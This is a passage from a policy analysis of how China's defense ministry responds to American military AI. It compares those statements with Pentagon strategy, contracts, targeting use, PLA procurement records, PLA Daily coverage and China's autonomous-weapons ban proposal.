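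The ministry can respond to a specific claim when a journalist asks about it. Five days after the written statement, a journalist asked Zhang about the accusation that China uses military exchanges to "punish or reward" the United States. According to Wang, he rejected it and blamed the American side for every difficulty in the relationship. He gave no examples. In the 2025 edition, the Pentagon did give examples, saying that the PLA had turned down a meeting with the US defense secretary in November 2024 and had not accepted a call from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. If someone had asked Zhang about the 2030 forecast in the same way, he might have had to address AI.

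The ministry also has a simpler reason to avoid the subject, which is that the PLA openly wants to use AI. One of the PLA's published goals for 2027 is to speed up intelligentization, so a spokesman could hardly dismiss the claim that it wants AI in its forces as a fabrication. He could have disputed the date, or argued that people would remain in control of whatever the PLA fields. The second argument would have fitted the ministry's principle of human primacy, which Wu had set out only a year earlier.

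Chinese commentators were readier than the ministry to argue about the details of the Pentagon's report. The military expert Zhang Junshe told Global Times that the Pentagon had played up the Chinese threat while listing the PLA's weaknesses in long-range logistics, according to Asia Times. He interpreted the report's new section on China's dependence on imported oil and gas as a hint that the United States would try to cut off those supplies in a war.

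### The "hacking empire" and the defense strategy

Zhang Xiaogang was more specific in April 2025, when a journalist asked about the Annual Threat Assessment from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. According to Xinhua's *Beijing: Smearing China can't help US remove 'hacking empire' label* (2025), he said that the United States was the main source of cyberattacks against China and could not shed its label as "the empire of hacking" by smearing China. He cited WikiLeaks, Edward Snowden and Stellar Wind, an American surveillance program that began after the September 11 attacks.

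These examples give Zhang's counter-charge some substance, because Snowden's documents did reveal American spying on a huge scale, but they are irrelevant to whether China hacks American networks. In Xinhua's account, Zhang did not deny any particular operation. He compared Washington to a thief crying "stop thief", an insult that works only if the listener is thinking about the accuser. He did not mention AI in this reply either.

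Zhang answered in the same tone when asked about reports that the US defense budget would reach $1 trillion. He said that "wanton use of force will not make America great again" and accused the US government of spending wealth taken from other countries on weapons.

By January 2026 the tone had changed. At the press conference on 29 January, a journalist summarized the Pentagon's new National Defense Strategy for Jiang Bin. The journalist said the United States would deter China "through strength, not confrontation", wanted more communication with the PLA, and would build a strong defense along the First Island Chain, the line of islands off China's coast that runs south from Japan.

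According to Seawaves (2026), Jiang replied that any attempt to contain or block China was "doomed to fail", but that China was willing to work with the United States on a steady relationship. He asked Washington to stop hyping a Chinese threat and saying one thing but doing another on China's core interests. He did not mention American wars, hegemony or nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *US urged to take objective, rational perception of China* (2026) led with his hope for a more objective American view of China.

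Jiang addressed both the offer and the threat in the American document, so his reply was more of an answer than Zhang's much longer statement of December 2024. He had replied in a similar way six weeks earlier, urging the United States to "recalibrate" its perception of China after the White House published its National Security Strategy. Xinhua's *US urged to recalibrate its strategic perception of China* (2025) shows that he was firm about Taiwan then. Jiang was not this mild on every subject, and he invoked *The Terminator* less than two months after the January press conference.

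### Chip export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022, partly to slow the PLA's use of AI. The Pentagon explained much of the military reasoning in its 2025 report. It argued that advanced chips are the "implied foundation" of the PLA's plans for an intelligentized force, and that they would help uncrewed vehicles interpret their surroundings, speed up command decisions and improve logistics. China was still behind the West in the most advanced graphics processors, the chips companies use to train and run large AI models.

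This alone would justify refusing to sell chips to the PLA. The case for restricting sales to Chinese companies also depends on a claim about "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of moving technology and resources between the civilian and military sectors. The Pentagon wrote that the policy gives the PLA an opportunity to adopt private AI breakthroughs through research funds, state laboratories, conferences and industrial parks. If so, a chip sold to a civilian laboratory may help the military.

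That step is the weakest part of the argument. In its discussion of language models, the Pentagon described channels through which technology could reach the PLA, which does not show that any transfers took place. The controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. In May 2024 Beijing put $47.5 billion into the third phase of its semiconductor fund. The Institute for the Study of War judged in its *China-Taiwan Weekly Update* (2025) that China regards heavy reliance on advanced American chips as a security risk and will keep working toward self-sufficiency. A supporter of the controls could answer that China would have done this anyway and that a delay is still worthwhile.

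According to the Pentagon, Beijing denounced US limits on advanced technology throughout 2024 as an attempt to suppress China's economic and technological development. The Pentagon did not separate the defense ministry's statements from those of other ministries.

The defense ministry's closest comments on chip export controls are indirect. In December 2024, Zhang named "China's development rights" among the lines that the United States must not cross if it wanted better military relations. That phrase could easily refer to chip controls, but Zhang did not mention chips. In July 2026, Jiang objected to stretching the concept of national security. His objection would also fit the controls, which Washington justifies on national security grounds, but he was answering a question about international rules for AI.

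No spokesman mentions chips in the published accounts of the ministry's replies to the three Pentagon reports, the 2025 threat assessment and the 2026 defense strategy. The ministry may still have addressed the export controls directly on another occasion, perhaps in answer to a journalist's question. The accounts also don't show whether it has deliberately left the controls to its civilian counterparts. That would be natural for a trade measure, and it would spare the defense ministry from discussing how much the PLA needs the chips.

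## What other evidence shows about AI in the two militaries

The ministry's spokesmen seldom give details that outsiders can check, but other sources provide some. The Pentagon issues policies and announces contracts. The PLA posts many of its tenders online and runs a daily newspaper. Both governments also take positions at international meetings, where diplomats have to define terms that a spokesman can leave vague.

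### American policy and contracts

The Pentagon's AI strategy of 9 January 2026 supports Jiang Bin's March 2026 warning about the pursuit of military dominance. The line "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance" appears above the opening paragraph, and the strategy then quotes an executive order that makes global AI dominance national policy (Department of War, 2026). The ministry's official English version is therefore close to describing the American aim, but the Chinese text goes further by accusing the US of seeking hegemony. The order's stated purposes are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. A country can want the best military AI without wanting to rule others, though Beijing has little reason to be reassured by that.

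The strategy also gives some support to the charge that the United States is pushing ahead without limits. According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, the strategy creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI. Defense One summed up the document, the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years, in the headline *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026).

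On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to provide AI on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Fudan University analysis that relies largely on Pentagon statements and American press reports, describes what this phrase means in practice. Google's contract reportedly says that the military should not use the company's models for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but gives Google no power to veto a lawful government decision. Because the Pentagon has several suppliers, no single company can do much to enforce its own rules.

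American officials answer that the law sets the limits on military AI. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon argued that a supplier's policies should not block lawful uses. This is a reasonable argument, since suppliers are not elected. Jiang's phrase "without limits" is also an exaggeration, because the law of war and the Pentagon's own rules still apply. But the Pentagon interprets many of those rules itself, on networks that outsiders cannot inspect.

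The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, updated in 2023. Designers must build such weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon must also test the hardware and software to reduce the risk of unintended attacks. The directive sets no fixed standard for what is appropriate, so it is about as vague here as the ministry's principle that people must lead. It is also department policy, not a statute, so the new board could presumably waive parts of it, although there is no sign that it has.

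The directive may be revised. In May 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told senators that policy on autonomous weapons "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. At the same hearing, Senator Joni Ernst worried that the military was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had foreseen. A Senate panel has since approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Any new rule will need to define "autonomous weapons", and Tan (2026) complains in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what the term means.

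### What American forces did with AI

The journalist who questioned Jiang in March said that US forces had used AI extensively against Venezuela and Iran, and there is evidence for both claims. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance recounts a February Reuters report, which cited the Wall Street Journal, that the military had used Claude in the operation to capture Nicolás Maduro. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines intelligence and helps staff choose targets. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, later said that forces had used it against Iran in strikes on 13,000 targets over 38 days.

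That is about 340 targets a day, a pace at which officers may well have had little time to question the software's output. Jiang described this danger when he warned against letting AI "excessively affect war decisions". But Stanley's figure doesn't include how many people checked each target or how often they rejected one. He said the tools helped forces "make better decisions, faster", but there isn't enough public evidence to tell whether the decisions were better.

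The same uncertainty applies to the worst known incident of the war, an explosion that killed at least 165 people at a school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February. An American official told the Associated Press anonymously that the United States had very likely carried out the strike. Although the Fudan center, as a Chinese institution, had a strong incentive to blame AI, it declined to do so because no public evidence connects Maven or any AI model to the choice of target.

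The charge about giving algorithms power over life and death has less support. No document here shows an American weapon choosing and killing people without a human decision, though the plans do point toward more autonomy. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine keeps the current rule that humans initiate actions but describes a possible future move to systems in which AI initiates them under human control. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet retelling a Western report on an internal document, so its wording should be read with caution.

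Funding and organizational changes are easier to document. The administration asked Congress to raise the budget of the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group from $225 million to $55 billion in one year. In June, Trump ordered the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). Hegseth later proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and two months after that an internal memo set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). These steps make Jiang's warning about algorithms more plausible as a forecast than as a description of 2026.

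None of these policies or contracts bears on the charge about sovereignty, which depends on whether the operations in Venezuela and Iran were legal.

### What the PLA is trying to buy

Two CSET studies of Chinese military procurement give the best public view of the PLA's own interest in AI. The first, *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), covers 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. The notices list 1,560 different winners. The 2,090 notices that included a price totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each.

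The organizations that individually won the most contracts were state-owned defense companies and research institutes with old ties to the PLA. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts were companies reporting no state ownership. This gives some support to the American argument that civilian AI reaches the Chinese military, which the Pentagon had made largely by listing possible channels. The number of contract notices rose from 1,039 in the last eight months of 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, an increase of about 20 percent, although the study gives it as 16 percent.

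The second study concerns what the PLA asked for. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, started from more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the same two years, translated them with a language model, and read a large subset by hand. The requests included:

- systems that would predict unrest and political tension from news and social media, to inform strategic decisions;
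- software to find and track ships, submarines, satellites and targets on land;
- a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away;
- a deepfake system with a library of samples in at least ten languages, and portable deepfake systems for use in Tibet.

Much of this resembles what the ministry criticizes. The researchers compare the decision-support tools to Maven. If AI can have too much influence on an American commander's choice of targets, it can do the same to a Chinese commander's. The risk may be greater in the PLA, because a commander whom the institution considers weak is in a poor position to overrule the tools it gave him. According to Probasco and colleagues, the PLA sees these tools partly as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

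However, the requests do not show that the PLA wants to remove people from the decision to kill. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking objects, which happens before anyone chooses a weapon. Probasco and colleagues left most requests for robots and autonomous vehicles, which are the most likely to involve such a decision, to a later study.

In October 2025, Reuters reviewed hundreds of Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records. About two dozen of the tenders and patents concerned drones that would recognize and track targets and fly in formation with little human intervention. A dozen PLA tenders from 2025 referred to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that the same job would take human planners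 48 hours. Reuters could not verify these claims.

Reuters also found 35 patent applications from military-linked academics that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, which the United States no longer lets companies sell to China. The ministry's spokesmen have been less open about chips than Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who runs a research center at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology and told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions affected its AI research "to some degree".

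In procurement records, a tender shows that a PLA unit wanted something and an award shows that it hired a supplier, but neither shows that the product works or that troops have it. The records omit classified purchases, so their totals are far too low to compare with the American budget. The CSET researchers found no requests for major weapons. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments.

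### What the PLA tells its own officers

The *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, promotes AI but also tells officers that AI will not replace them. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Between 2018 and 2025, the number of articles about AI rose from 967 to 2,513 a year, and the number stating that a human commander keeps the final decision, or the responsibility for it, rose from 45 to 153.

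The second message therefore grew slightly faster than the first, from about five articles for every hundred on AI to about six, but it has remained a small share of the coverage. Lim counted keywords and nearby phrases, so the figures measure how often the newspaper used certain language, and some articles may use it only in passing.

The newspaper usually argues that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. Lim calls the repetition of this argument evidence of "institutional commitment" and makes no claim about what officers privately believe, which is sensible because nothing appears in the newspaper without authorization. But the articles are in Chinese and address the PLA's own members, so it is harder to dismiss human primacy as something the ministry invented for foreigners.

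Lim's main point is that the PLA insists experienced commanders are irreplaceable while Xi removes them. Lim interprets both the purges and the turn to AI as signs that Xi does not fully trust the PLA's competence. This motive is Lim's inference, but it is consistent with the CSET finding about the officer corps.

The *PLA Daily* repeatedly promises commanders that they will stay in charge, but it also continues to promote military AI. On 24 October 2026 it ran an article on seizing the moment for military intelligentization. The article opens with Friedrich Engels's remark that new military technology changes how armies fight almost by force, often against the will of their commanders, which fits poorly with the newspaper's promises.

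Chinese specialists have expressed doubts about military AI for years. For *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, Bresnick (2024) read 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and found 59 that discussed obstacles to using military AI. PLA-affiliated authors wrote 20 of the 59, and most of the rest came from defense companies and universities. Many authors worried that unreliable systems could start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on their own side. They also worried that China was behind the United States.

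Those articles predate the current generation of language models, but researchers still express similar doubts. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) reports that PLA and defense industry researchers recommended DeepSeek for uses from electronic warfare to drones. In some of the same literature, researchers warned that a compact version produced unstable or overaggressive target assignments, and that opaque reasoning could weaken human oversight of lethal operations. They were writing for colleagues who might have to rely on these systems, so their concern is probably real. Their influence on procurement is unknown.

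### The weapons China would ban

China's diplomats have defined which autonomous weapons they would prohibit, and the definition is very narrow. In a 2022 working paper for UN talks, which CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), a glossary from Tsinghua University, quotes, China says that an "unacceptable" weapon has at least these five characteristics:

1. It is lethal.
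2. No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in its mission.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns and expands its functions in ways that exceed human prediction.

A weapon must meet all five conditions to fall under the ban. A drone that hunts people by itself would not be banned if it had a working off switch, or if its software stayed the same after launch. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the fourth condition alone limits the ban largely to weapons that no military could lawfully use. The PLA would probably not have to give up any system.

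China proposes to regulate the remaining weapons, which it calls "acceptable". They would always have to stay under human control, allow people to intervene at any time, and comply with humanitarian law. In the same paper, China argues that general prohibitions could undermine countries' legitimate defense. The Tsinghua scholars define "meaningful human control" more strictly, with people confirming critical steps such as verifying the target and launching the strike. They note that this is an academic concept, not an official Chinese military term.

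Ambassador Shen Jian repeated the broader principle at the UN on 15 June 2026, saying that all relevant weapon systems should remain under human control at all times, according to Fudan University. He also called military AI an irreversible trend. Taken literally, his statement would rule out far more than the 2022 definition does. But China would ban only the narrow class of weapons in that definition, while the broader principle depends on what each state considers "control".

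China and the United States both declined to join the declaration at the third summit on responsible military AI, in A Coruña, Spain, as Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports. Before China declined, its delegation explained its concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" at the summit. Washington had earlier promoted a political declaration of its own, while Beijing prefers its Global AI Governance Initiative and the UN. The refusals weaken the ministry's contrast between a responsible China and a reckless America, though they don't prove that either government rejects the principles in the summit's declaration.

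In November 2024 Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, the one specific limit the two countries have agreed on. Britain and France have made similar statements, according to Breaking Defense (2025). CNAS (2026) noted that Trump and Xi did not discuss AI in depth when they met in October 2025, and that no follow-up talks had taken place by early May 2026. Later that month the two leaders agreed in Beijing to start a government dialogue on AI.

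Chinese scholars see the nuclear understanding as valuable but limited. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua calls it a clear red line, but considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and expects verification to be difficult. Qi Haotian of Peking University adds that AI can also enter at many points in the system that informs the person who presses the button. A leader who acts on a false warning from an algorithm would still be complying with the understanding.

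### Persuasion, fear or both

Beijing may want to shape international rules and opinion while giving up little itself, which would explain the ministry's line. The best evidence is the 2022 definition, which lets China campaign for a ban on killer robots that would not restrict its own weapons programs, and appeal to countries that worry about American power. The ministry's habit of condemning American AI without discussing Chinese AI also fits this explanation.

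The *PLA Daily* articles count against a purely cynical version of this view. The newspaper was telling officers in 2018 that humans must make the final decision, well before the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic gave the ministry something to criticize. A government can also believe in the rules it proposes even when they suit it.

Others treat the ministry's worry as sincere. *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Jiang Tianjiao, 2026) argues that language models are too unpredictable for lethal autonomous weapons and that the American push could set off an arms race. Jiang works at Fudan and made these remarks to China Daily, a state newspaper, so they are close to the official line. The articles that Bresnick studied are better evidence, because in them specialists discuss technical problems with each other and admit Chinese weaknesses, though Bresnick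 warns that censorship may have affected what they wrote.

A military that fears falling behind the United States in AI will buy more of it, as the PLA is doing, whereas one that mainly feared losing control of AI would presumably want limits on everyone, including itself. Chinese complaints often concern the American lead. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, for example, Xiao objects that Washington has broadened its definition of national security and tightened export controls to win an "AI race" against China. The ministry made a similar objection in July 2026.

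Qi gives the most convincing account of how both fears can operate together. He thinks each side sees the other's deployments as pressure to catch up, and that the two could "win the race but lose security". He also says both countries hope to use the technology to change the status quo in their favor, not merely preserve it. His account is more candid than anything the ministry has said, and it is hard to reconcile with Chen Xi's assurance in November that China does not engage in arms races with anyone.

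This combined explanation is weak because almost any statement fits it. It would be easier to judge how much of the ministry's concern is about control if China accepted a limit that made the PLA give something up, such as a ban that didn't cover only weapons that are impossible to stop. It would also help if the ministry explained how people stay in charge of the PLA's own systems. In 2025, Reuters asked the ministry about its military use of AI and got no reply.
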